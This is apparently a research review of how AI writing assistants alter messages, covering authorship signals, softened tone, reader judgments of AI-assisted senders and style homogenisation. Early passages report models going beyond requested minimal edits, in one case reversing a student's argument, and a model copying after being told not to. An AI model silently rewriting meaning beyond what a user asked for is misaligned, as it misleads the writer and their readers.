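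One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". When asked to correct only the grammar, Claude Haiku changed the first part to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and removed "perhaps". The student's reason now favours self-driving cars, but the conclusion is still against them.

The models also changed the mix of words much more than the students did, even when the prompt asked for only the necessary corrections.

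| Change from the draft | Students' revisions | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | 57% to 90% more | 40% to 87% more |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | 40% to 60% fewer | 31% to 56% fewer |

When making general revisions, the models used 37 to 54 per cent more positive words and 24 to 38 per cent more negative ones. They also added emotional words when making minimal edits. A text can become both more emotional and less personal, since a phrase like "a thrilling opportunity" adds feeling without mentioning anyone who feels it. The emotional changes were even larger when the models didn't see the expert's comments, so the comments about content don't seem to explain why the models went beyond grammar.

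The students' small revisions aren't necessarily the ideal, because some students may have done as little as they could. A model that makes larger changes might improve an essay, but it should not make them when the user has asked for minimal edits.

To measure meaning more broadly, the researchers used a program called MiniLM, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts about similar things get similar numbers. The models' revisions moved further from the drafts than the students' did, and mostly in the same direction. Van Nuenen also used MiniLM but concluded that rewriting left the meaning of the personal stories largely intact. The originals and rewrites had an average similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for unrelated texts.

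MiniLM is poorly suited to settling this. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used it to identify who wrote each text, and its accuracy fell only from 38.5 to 36.0 per cent when they shuffled the words. A measure that depends so little on word order could easily miss the difference between perks that don't outweigh the cons and cons that don't outweigh the perks. The essay results also held with other programs of this kind, but a reader comparing the two versions sentence by sentence would give better evidence.

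In an experiment from the same project, 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. Of the 55 who could use GPT-4o mini, about half had it write much of their essay. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 per cent higher among these heavy users than among the 45 people who had no model. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with them.

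However, the participants decided how much to use the model. People without a strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let it write, which would produce more neutral essays even if the model didn't change what anyone wanted to say. People who used it only a little, for information or advice, wrote essays much like those of people working alone.

Having a model write the whole message may also change what it emphasizes. One study compared pairs of reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference. A detection program had classed one review in each pair as written by a person and the other as written by a model. The model-written reviews commented less on clarity and more on reproducibility, and gave slightly higher scores (4.43 against 4.13 on average). The reviewer may not have formed an opinion of the paper, and if they had, the author would learn less about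 it from a model-written review.

### Signs of who wrote it

A computer can tell writers apart by their habits of wording and punctuation. Malik and Awan measured how many of these habits remain after a language model rewrites a text for clarity and professionalism. They trained two programs on texts by known authors, then had the programs identify who wrote other texts, before and after rewriting. One program counts short sequences of letters and words, and the other, LUAR, is a neural network trained to recognise authors. The rewriting model was the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a very small model from 2024.

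| Texts | Chance | Letter and word counts, before / after | LUAR, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 2% | 81.0% / 42.5% | 81.5% / 15.0% |
| Work emails | 5% | 93.8% / 65.1% | 71.3% / 18.8% |
| News articles | 4% | 91.0% / 81.0% | 71.0% / 70.0% |

LUAR's accuracy fell by 66.5 percentage points for blogs and 52.5 for emails. It hardly changed for news, because each journalist covered a particular subject and rewriting didn't change the subject. GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash also lowered accuracy on blogs and emails, by 52.5 to 60.5 points, so the result doesn't depend on Qwen's small size.

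LUAR identified all 20 bloggers when given eight original posts from each, but its accuracy levelled off at about half as it was given more rewritten posts. Asking the rewriting model to preserve the author's voice didn't prevent most of the loss in accuracy. Correcting only grammar and spelling lowered the accuracy of the letter and word counts on blogs by 5 points instead of 38.5.

LUAR had learned each author's style from unpolished texts. A colleague who had only received someone's polished emails might learn to recognise the polished style instead, unless other people's polished emails sounded the same. Recipients can also identify a sender by name and by what they know about the sender's life. Losing a recognisable style matters more when the name is in doubt, for instance when someone has to decide whether an urgent request for money really comes from their brother. The loss can also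 help a whistleblower who doesn't want an employer to recognise their writing.

### Tools that learn how a user writes

If a general request to preserve the writer's voice isn't enough, a tool could adapt to what the user wants for each kind of recipient. Before drafting an email, the tool in *PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the user describe their relationship with the recipient, including how well they know each other and who has more power. Brown and Levinson's formula for politeness also depends on both, but people often leave them out of a prompt.

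PersonaMail then divides its draft into parts, such as the greeting and the justification. The user can change the approach in only one part, for example by replacing a vague excuse with a full explanation. After writing a good apology to a mentor, the user can save the settings for "Familiar Senior Academic Mentors" and adapt them when asking another mentor for a favour. The tool also records the user's edits and the reasons for them so that it can offer the same edits later.

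Sixteen people tried PersonaMail and the ordinary Gemini chatbot with Gmail, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. They rated PersonaMail's first drafts 5.81 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.31 for the chatbot's. Their first email with PersonaMail took about 18 minutes, compared with 15 for the chatbot, but later PersonaMail emails took about 9. The edits people saved included "don't be so sappy", "don't be too humble" and "remove the pleasantries", so they were partly using the tool to undo the model's usual warmth.

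The test's design favoured PersonaMail. Everyone used the ordinary chatbot first and then did similar tasks with PersonaMail, so practice alone would have saved them some time. Participants also rated their own emails, and no recipient read them. The results show that people preferred the emails they wrote with PersonaMail, but not that those emails sounded like them.

Another approach is to give a model samples of someone's writing and ask it to imitate them. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) tried this with ordinary writers, including 150 people who wrote work emails. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) reports that the models did better with emails and news than with blogs and forums, where people write less formally and vary their style more.

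Gupta and Ishihara tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 Amazon reviewers. An imitation succeeded if a version of LUAR placed it close enough to the reviewer's real texts to count as the same author's work. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5 per cent. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

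Even Gemini's success came largely from copying. Its reviews copied about 700 sentences word for word from the samples, while the reviewers had repeated only 58 of their own sentences between sets of reviews. Telling Gemini not to copy hardly reduced the copying.

Writers with a consistent style were easier to imitate, especially for Gemini, but an unusual style made no clear difference. The researchers picked reviewers with especially consistent styles, so most people would probably be harder to imitate. A person's emails are likely to be inconsistent because people adapt to their readers, writing "hey" to a friend and "would it be possible" to a manager. This is a reason to give a model samples written to the same kind of recipient, as PersonaMail does with its saved settings, though nobody has compared this with choosing samples regardless of recipient.

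LUAR may also detect things that a friend would miss. In *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026), friends and colleagues of one of the researchers chatted with two partners at once, each claiming to be him. A system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, played him using ten years of his messages, a personality test and a short autobiography. In 7 of 10 rounds, they picked the system over a friend who was imitating him. In 13 of 20 rounds, they picked the real man over the system.

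Neither result is distinguishable from guessing. People weren't clearly better at the game without a model either. In groups of three who knew each other well, they told the real person from the impostor in 17 of 30 rounds. The players exchanged short messages about set problems, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, so they had few chances to reveal themselves.

*Individual Turing Test* (2026) suggests that people who know the sender can notice a difference between the sender's own writing and a model's imitation. Seven acquaintances of one person chose that person's real replies more often than any model's imitations, while five strangers liked some imitations at least as much as the real replies. With so few judges, the finding needs a larger test, preferably one in which friends read whole emails.

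### Who gains from polishing

People who write in a second language may have the most to gain. *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) argues that models could reduce the extra work scientific English takes for researchers with other first languages. Polishing can also give people confidence. In *Rambler in the Wild* (2025), a study of people who dictated their writing and had a model tidy it, one participant was impressed that her English diary looked more like a native speaker's, and saw the changes as a way to learn.

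Native speakers can also benefit from rewriting. Yao and colleagues cite research showing that people overestimate how well their tone comes across in an email, because they hear the tone they intended in their heads as they write. In the workplace game, many drafts had the right message in the wrong tone, and removing a line like "you're both fired" hides little of the sender's personality from the recipient.

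Rewriting may harm the same people it helps. *Accurate but Natural?* (2026) warns that models can rewrite more than a learner needs and lose the learner's own structure. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) predicts that rewriting will push second-language writers towards American English, because it dominates the models' training text. Someone who needs help with a sentence about perks and cons may also be less likely to notice when the model reverses its meaning. If every researcher's prose starts to follow the same norms, reviewers may become less tolerant of prose that doesn't.

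Limiting the model to grammar should reduce these problems, but the evidence is mixed. This limit preserved most signs of authorship in Malik and Awan's tests, while the models that edited the student essays rewrote freely even when asked for minimal edits. The two studies used different models, texts and measures, so it isn't clear why their results differ. It is safer for writers to ask the model for a list of suggested corrections, or for comments on the tone, and make the changes themselves. This takes longer, but a writer who types out the new sentence is more likely to notice if a correction removes a word like "perhaps".

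## What the recipient can still infer about the sender

Recipients can infer things about a sender from the wording of a message. "Where's your bit of the report?" and "any chance you could send me your bit today?" are requests for the same thing, but the first suggests that the sender is annoyed. Wording also gives clues to the sender's education, effort and respect for the recipient. A model that rewrites a message can remove these clues or add misleading ones. A recipient who learns that a model helped may also think less of the sender, even if the text is the same.

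Clues are more convincing when they are hard to fake. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, apply this idea from signalling theory in economics to apologies. A handwritten note is better evidence of remorse than a text message because it takes more time and effort. Rudeness can be convincing for a similar reason. Swearing at a manager takes no effort but may get an employee fired, so the manager has reason to think the anger is real.

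### How much polishing hides

Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested how much a reader can still tell about the sender from a polished message. They used about 34,000 English texts, including tweets, online comments and requests, that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress. Four small open models from 2024 and 2025 rewrote the texts with the prompt "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning."

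Chen and Chen trained programs to estimate each quality from unpolished texts, then ran them on both the originals and the polished versions. They compared the two results with a measure called retention:

retention = correlation between the reader's estimates and the senders' states after polishing / the same correlation before polishing

A sender's state is how hostile, polite or distressed they are. Nobody had asked the senders about their state, so Chen and Chen used human ratings of the original texts instead. When Llama 3.1 8B polished the comments, the correlation for toxicity fell from 0.830 to 0.345, so retention was 42 per cent (0.345/0.830). For irony and topic, which are categories rather than scales, they used measures of accuracy instead of correlation.

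The table compares Qwen3-14B, which polishes text lightly, with Llama 3.1 8B, which polishes it heavily. The last column is a control in which a program translated each text into German and back, which rewords the text but isn't meant to improve it.

| | Qwen3-14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens changed | 10% | 36% | 21% |
| Toxicity retained | 94% | 42% | 92% |
| Politeness retained | 97% | 67% | 89% |
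| Distress retained | 101% | 86% | 98% |
| Emotional intensity retained | 98% | 93% | 93% |
| Irony retained | 101% | 101% | 97% |
| Topic retained | 99% | 98% | 98% |

Chen and Chen conclude from the control that rewording alone doesn't cause the loss. The fairest comparison is between back-translation, which changed 21 per cent of the tokens, and Qwen2.5-7B, which changed 25 per cent. Qwen2.5-7B retained only 76 per cent of the toxicity signal, while back-translation retained 92 per cent, which supports their conclusion. For politeness, however, the two were nearly level, at 90 and 89 per cent.

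Across 14 combinations of polisher and request, retention of the toxicity signal fell by an average of 9.7 percentage points for each additional tenth of the tokens changed. The average fall was 7.8 points for politeness, 2.5 for emotional intensity, 2.1 for distress, and less than 1 for irony, empathy, topic and whether a text was positive or negative. Retention also depends on which words change. When asked to preserve the writer's exact tone, Llama changed about as much as before but retained 64 per cent of the toxicity signal instead of 42. Qwen3-14B preserved the tone by changing only 2 per cent of the tokens.

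Other requests made more difference. When asked to make the text more professional, Llama retained 28 per cent of the toxicity signal and even Qwen3-14B retained only 60 per cent. When asked to correct only grammar, spelling and punctuation, both models retained at least 98 per cent.

Polishing obscures toxicity and politeness most because people often express hostility in ways that style guides advise against. Llama removed repeated punctuation from 84 per cent of the messages that contained it, profanity from 82 per cent and exclamation marks from 71 per cent. It also refused to polish 7.5 per cent of the texts in the toxicity test, nearly all of them very hostile. The retention figures exclude these texts.

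Llama's polishing narrowed the gap between the most and least toxic comments. It lowered the toxicity estimates for the most toxic fifth by 1.88 standard deviations, but for the least toxic fifth by only 0.16. The paper's title refers to a similar technique in sound recording, which makes loud passages quieter and so closer in volume to soft ones. However, polishing made messages seem more distressed at every original level of distress, especially those from the calmest senders, so it can make a calm person sound upset.

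In the paper's main example, human raters gave a mildly dismissive comment a toxicity of 0.17 and an openly hostile one 0.89, on a scale from 0 to 1. The program's estimates were 0.33 and 0.93 for the originals, but 0.04 and 0.01 for Llama's polished versions, so its scores no longer distinguished the two comments. The hostile comment now scored lower, but this reversal means little because both scores are almost zero.

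In the example, Llama changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". This removed the insult, but also the writer's expectation that a drunk person would be responsible, so the reader loses some of the content as well as the tone.

### Whether readers can correct for it

A recipient can easily correct for some of the changes a model makes to a message. If a model made every message sound three points less angry on a ten-point scale, a recipient who knew this could add the three points back. But if the model turned both "I'm a bit annoyed" and "I'm furious" into "I was disappointed", the recipient couldn't tell which one the sender had written, however many polished messages they had read. Chen and Chen call the first kind of change a shift and the second a collapse.

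To separate the two, they trained new programs on polished texts, paired with the human ratings of the originals. For toxicity after Llama's polishing, the correlation rose from 0.345 to 0.533, compared with 0.830 for unpolished comments, so retraining recovered 39 per cent of what polishing had removed. For politeness, it recovered 54 per cent. Retraining didn't help for distress and emotional intensity, where there was less to recover.

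Disclosing the polishing helped very little. Chen and Chen told a language model, Qwen3-14B, that an AI assistant had polished the messages and asked it to judge what the original writer felt. The correlation for its toxicity judgments rose only from 0.19 to 0.21, compared with 0.52 on the original messages.

One kind of program, trained on at most 4,000 examples, failed to recover the other 61 per cent, but a better program might recover more. A recipient who knows the sender can also draw on earlier messages or the history of a dispute. A person working from the text alone, though, might recover less than the program did, because nobody receives thousands of polished messages labelled with the sender's real mood.

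Chen and Chen also simulated what happens when a program ranks comments by toxicity and half of the senders polish theirs with Llama. Among the most hostile tenth of senders, the program found 73 per cent of those who wrote unaided and 6 per cent of those who polished. Whether this is a failure depends on the ranking's purpose. A moderator who wants to protect readers from abuse may not need to remove a comment that is no longer abusive. But a moderator looking for people likely to harass somebody will miss most of those who polish.

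The paper warns that polishing could also hide distress from people who might help. Its results provide little evidence of this, since even Llama retained 86 per cent of the distress signal and rankings by distress barely changed.

### When softening is a loss

Chen and Chen's readers were all programs, so the results don't show what a person would notice. The models that polished the texts were small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and differed so much from one another that Llama's 42 per cent is a poor guide to the assistants of late 2026. Many of the texts were public comments that their writers might never have wanted to polish.

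The ratings also measure how hostile a comment seemed to other people, which may differ from how hostile its writer felt. Someone who swears cheerfully among friends could get a high toxicity rating. If a model removes the swearing from a message to a stranger, the stranger may get a more accurate impression of the sender.

Even when the anger is real, the sender may have good reason to hide it. People have long waited until they calmed down, or asked a friend to read an angry letter before sending it. The recipient then learns less about the sender's mood, but has no right to know every passing mood.

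*Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) treats rewriting as a way to stop programs from inferring a writer's emotions. In one example, Apple's professional style removed the words "I feel greedy and wrong" and left only a remark about being tempted to keep one's thoughts to oneself. But in another, it changed "I felt anger" to "I experienced intense anger", so a sender who wants to hide an emotion still has to check the result.

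Softening harms the recipient when it hides something they would have acted on. If a model turns a tenant's furious email about broken heating into a polite enquiry, the tenant may wait longer for the repair, and the landlord loses a warning that the tenant is about to complain to the council. In other cases, the sender gains at the recipient's expense. For example, someone deciding whether to meet a former business partner alone would want to know how angry that person is, and a softened message could hide it.

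The sender's request to the model also matters. Someone who asks it to make an email less angry has chosen to hold the anger back, as a tactful person does, but someone who asks only for polishing may just want better sentences and not notice that the model has also removed the anger. In Chen and Chen's tests, limiting the model to correcting grammar, spelling and punctuation avoided nearly all of this unintended loss.

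### Readers who don't know that a model helped

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested human readers in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. They had 1,501 British adults give their opinion on three political proposals each, as a rating, as bullet points and as a paragraph. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a new paragraph based on one of these three versions. Participants could edit the new paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but changed it only 23 per cent of the time. About 10,000 other people, who were not told that AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers.

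On scales from 0 to 100, the writers seemed 9.6 points more optimistic with AI, 7.8 more confident, 4.5 more extreme, 4.5 friendlier and 3.7 less angry. Their paragraphs seemed 9.5 points clearer and 23.4 points more informative.

Readers also judged the writers' backgrounds differently. The odds of a higher education rating were 5.3 times as great, the odds of a higher income rating were 4.4 times as great, and the odds of being taken for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as great. Multiplying the odds by 4.1 would raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 80 per cent.

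Hesitant writers also became harder to tell from confident ones. Writers who seemed unconfident in their own paragraphs gained about 18 points in rated confidence with AI, while those who seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Some of this could be chance, because a writer with an unusually low first score tends to score higher the second time. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell from 24.1 to 20.5, which this kind of chance doesn't explain.

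The model wrote most of the AI paragraphs from only a rating or bullet points, and in those cases readers' ratings on the 0–100 scales moved by an average of about 10 points. When the model had the writer's full paragraph, they moved about half as much, by 6.0 points if the request was to improve it and 4.8 if the request was to rewrite it.

Röttger and colleagues call these changes distortions, but they measured them against the impression that the writer's own paragraph gave, which may have been wrong. A graduate who writes in a hurry may seem less educated than they are. Writers preferred the AI version in 63 per cent of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

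Most writers said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme, but warning new groups of writers that it tends to do so didn't make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference either. Röttger and colleagues then had the model write several drafts and used a program to pick the one closest to the writer's own position. This roughly halved the increase in extremeness, but writers preferred the AI version 49 per cent of the time, down from 59.

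The changed impressions affected what readers did. In one experiment, readers received 20 pence and could give some of it to a paragraph's author, who would get three times that amount and could return a share. They gave AI-assisted authors 1.56 pence more. In another, the AI paragraphs changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more out of 100. Both effects were largest for the writers whose impression the model had changed most. But these writers' own paragraphs had tended to make a weak impression, so the AI version could improve on them more easily.

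Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, also found that changed text can improve impressions, this time in live conversations. They had 219 pairs discuss a political issue in a chat app and randomly chose who saw replies suggested by an older Google system, which could be sent with one click. People couldn't see whether their partner had this option. The random assignment allowed the researchers to estimate the effect of using the suggestions. When a partner used more of them, people saw that partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them.

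A second experiment, with 291 pairs, varied the suggestions. Conversations were more negative with negative suggestions than with positive suggestions, but only because of the suggestions people sent, as the messages they wrote themselves hardly differed. Short stock replies are very different from a whole email by a current chatbot, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

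A message may also pass through more than one model, as when the sender's assistant drafts an email and the recipient's assistant summarises it. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested an extreme case in *Lost Before Translation*, passing texts through Gemini 3 Flash 100 times and asking it each time to share the important parts with the next AI agent. Human readers found the results more credible and polished than the originals, but they remembered fewer facts and found the emotional texts less moving. About nine of the 26 details in a news article survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, and asking for a version for a human reader restored almost nothing. Because asking for the important parts encourages the model to leave things out, the findings apply more to summarising than to polishing.

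### Knowing or suspecting that a model helped

Hohenstein and colleagues also asked people how often they thought their partner had used suggested replies. People who suspected frequent use rated their partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them, regardless of how often the partner had actually used suggestions. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 with actual use. A person could therefore benefit from using suggestions but still be judged more harshly if their partner suspects it.

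This second result doesn't show that suspicion causes dislike. Someone who found their partner cold may have concluded afterwards that the partner was clicking on stock replies. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) may have the same problem. In that study, people judged texts by fictional freelance writers. Those who suspected a writer of using AI rated the writing lower and were less willing to hire the writer, but they may have been suspicious because they disliked the text.

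Zhu and Molnar avoided this problem by deciding what each reader knew. They asked 647 Americans to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. The email was a thank-you from a friend, an application to work as a nanny, a cover letter or feedback from a colleague, and ChatGPT-4o had written all of them. The table shows readers' average impression of Alex over ten traits such as sincerity and intelligence, where 0 is the average for everyone in the study.

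| What readers knew | Impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about who wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or AI could have written it | 0.13 |
| AI wrote it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

All four groups read the same emails, so the fall from 0.39 to −0.94 came entirely from what they knew about the authorship. Readers who knew nothing about it judged Alex much as if Alex had written every word. Molnar told PsyPost that people penalise the sender only when they know or strongly suspect that the sender used AI.

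Zhu and Molnar used the third group to estimate how likely readers thought it was that AI had written the email. They treated the impression as a weighted average of the impressions when readers knew the answer:

probability of AI = (0.13 − 0.39) / (−0.94 − 0.39) = 0.20

The unrounded figure is 19.4 per cent, which Zhu and Molnar consider naive because 46 per cent of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks. But it may be a sensible guess, since the question was about emails that AI had written in full, and a person who used AI once in two weeks probably wrote most of their messages without it. The readers who knew nothing are better evidence of naivety, because they seem to have made no allowance for AI.

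The published version of the study has two experiments and more than 1,300 participants. In The Conversation, Molnar reports that people who often used AI were no more suspicious than others when they knew nothing about who or what had written a message. When they knew that AI had written it, they penalised the sender only slightly less than others did.

Telling readers that Alex changed nothing is a harsh test, because many senders use a model only to improve their own draft. Zhu and Molnar cite an earlier study of apologies in which the penalty was smaller when the sender had used AI only for translation or grammar. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025), 261 people in Japan judged the writers of several texts, then judged them again after being told that AI had generated or edited a share of each text, which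 varied from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o had in fact written all the texts.

Readers generally found the authors less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable after the disclosure. The drop was largest for social and personal writing, such as a letter of thanks, and smaller among readers who knew more about AI. Since the same people rated each author twice, some may have changed their answers because they thought they were expected to. Many readers explained that the author had made less effort or seemed less sincere. *Human 2.0?*, a review of this research, similarly concludes that people object more to the sender handing over the effort than to AI itself.

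A sender who admits to using AI may seem lazy, while one who stays silent will usually get credit for writing the message. Recipients and senders also disagree about when disclosure is necessary. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) found that readers thought disclosure was necessary more often than writers did. When the writer had used AI with little deliberate intention, readers thought disclosure was more necessary and writers thought it was less necessary.

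### Applications that no longer show effort

People who read many similar messages from strangers seem to adjust by giving tailored writing less weight. On Freelancer.com, workers apply for short jobs with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (*Making Talk Cheap*, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for coding jobs on the site between 2021 and 2024, and used a language model to score how well each proposal in a large sample was tailored to the job. Before ChatGPT came out, an increase of one standard deviation in tailoring improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $25.67. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same increase was worth $14.85.

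On one job website, a tailored proposal used to be evidence of effort. Applicants who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023, the website introduced a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored. Across the website, tailoring no longer predicted a five-star rating.

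The proposals on Freelancer.com varied more in tailoring than before, with a standard deviation of 4.63, up from 2.96, on an 18-point scale. Employers could still see which proposals were tailored, but could no longer infer much about the applicant from the tailoring. Chen and Chen describe a different loss, in which polished messages become too similar to tell apart.

Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. These figures probably overstate the effect up to 2024, since real employers still gave tailored proposals some weight.

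Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the launch of the same tool, looking at jobs in internet marketing and in PHP, a programming language for websites. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer fell by 52 per cent. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't see who had used it, so applicants who had tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit too. The fall was larger among employers who had recently hired for similar work, perhaps because they noticed that the letters had changed. The readers in Zhu and Molnar's experiment saw only one email, so they couldn't have noticed a change like this.

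Employers relied more on applicants' records instead. The correlation between getting a reply and a worker's reputation score on the website rose by 22 per cent, which may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages during the five months after the launch. Workers who spent longer editing the tool's draft were more likely to get an offer, so effort still seemed to help.

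Employers can also ask for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a supervised work trial. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) uses a mathematical model of this choice to show that AI can make everyone worse off overall even if employers still identify the best applicants. In the model, weaker applicants can match an ordinary good application, so stronger ones have to produce something much more impressive, and the extra work can outweigh the time that AI saves. Longer work trials don't always help employers, because the company that sells the AI tool may respond by changing its product and prices to suit weaker applicants.

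## Whether writers come to sound alike

People who write with the same model produce texts that resemble each other more than texts people write alone do. It is less certain that published writing as a whole has become more uniform, because some writers don't use a model and others edit its output. Models may also change how people write or speak without their help. Some words that ChatGPT uses unusually often have spread in unscripted speech, but people can share a few words and still sound quite different. The writing experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, while some of the evidence from published texts and podcasts extends into 2026.

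### Indian and American writers

In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Sixty-five participants, chosen at random, saw suggestions from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, whenever they paused. Each suggestion continued their sentence by up to ten words, and they could accept it by pressing one key.

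| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Share of the text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |
| Suggestions accepted, average per text | 25% | 19% |

Both groups wrote much faster with suggestions. The time they saved did not differ significantly, and the Indians did at least as well as the Americans on total time, which is what matters to someone writing an email. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the Americans benefited more, because each suggestion they accepted added more to their speed. The Indians also changed suggestions slightly more often, in 63.5 per cent of texts compared with 59.4 per cent for the Americans. The statistical test for this difference counted 100 resamples of the same data as new observations, so it overstates how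 certain the result is.

The researchers used a program like MiniLM to measure the similarity of texts on the same topic. The average similarity between an Indian writer's text and an American writer's rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 when both writers had them. Texts by writers from the same country also became more alike.

These scores can't show which group moved towards the other, so Agarwal and colleagues compared each assisted group with the other country's unassisted writers. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did. Both groups therefore seem to have moved towards a shared style that was closer to how the Americans already wrote. The Indians also took more of their text from the model, which may partly explain why they moved further.

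A program trained to tell Indian from American writers was right 90.6 per cent of the time when they wrote without suggestions and 83.5 per cent when they wrote with them. For the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, not far above guessing. The drop for emails is the best evidence of a change in style, because an email about leave doesn't contain cultural references such as biryani or Thanksgiving. Better grammar doesn't explain the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

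The suggestions may also have changed what people wrote about. GPT-4o's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Three Indian participants chose sushi when they had suggestions, and none did without them. Others kept their own subject but described it more vaguely. One unassisted text about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and decorating the house with earthen lamps, while an assisted one called the festival a time "filled with happiness and warmth".

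*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) warns that similarity scores of this kind mainly reflect text length. Length is unlikely to explain these results, because all four groups wrote texts of similar length. However, each text appears in many of the pairs, so the tests again overstate how certain the results are. Trott, in *Language models and language change*, describes an earlier experiment in which suggestions from InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, made people's essays more alike, while suggestions from the base model GPT-3 did not.

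### Rewriting and signs of the author

Language models can also narrow the differences between writers by rewriting their finished drafts. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024 or earlier, rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science abstracts from before ChatGPT. They scored each text for complexity and calculated the variance of the scores, which is higher when the texts differ more.

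When the models rephrased the texts or corrected their syntax and grammar, the variance in complexity fell significantly in 10 of 12 combinations of model, request and type of text. It fell by half when Llama 3 rephrased the stories, but rose by about a quarter when Llama 3 corrected the abstracts. Lower variance means only that the texts became more alike in complexity, and equally complex stories can still have very different voices.

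Sourati and colleagues also trained programs to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then ran the programs on rewritten versions. The table shows F1 scores, where 1 is perfect.

| Trait | Original texts | Rewritten texts | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 |
| Political affiliation | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 |
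| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 |

The programs lost about 85 per cent of their advantage over guessing when predicting age, which they hadn't predicted well to begin with, and between about a third and a half for the other traits. They also mistook authors for older people, men or Democrats more often than before. Because the programs had learned only from original texts, some of the loss may be a shift that a reader could learn to correct, as Chen and Chen found for toxicity.

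Some links between personality and word choice survived rewriting. People who score high on neuroticism used more negative words, with a correlation of 0.190 before rewriting and 0.199 after. Sourati and colleagues count the link between extraversion and pronouns among those that weakened, but that correlation fell only from 0.064 to 0.055, just enough to lose statistical significance at the usual threshold.

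### Published writing

In the same project, Sourati and colleagues tracked complexity month by month in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts. The data run from 2018 to November 2024, but end a year earlier for the news. After ChatGPT's release, the variance in complexity declined in all three collections. In the abstracts it was already declining, but the decline became nearly three times as fast. In the news articles it dropped abruptly at the time of the release, which is surprisingly soon if reporters first had to start using ChatGPT.

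They then tested whether the share of texts a detector classed as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the stories and abstracts but not for the news. They suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles, but they chose that site partly because it regulates its writers less than larger outlets do. For Reddit, the test looked back up to 20 months, and only 24 months of the data come after ChatGPT's release. A change in who was posting could also have raised the share of AI text and lowered the variance.

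A much longer record gives less support to the idea that writing has become uniform. In *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026) analysed 14,262 papers from all 44 meetings of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction, between 1982 and 2026. Papers for the 2024 meeting were submitted in September 2023, so their authors were the first who could have made much use of ChatGPT.

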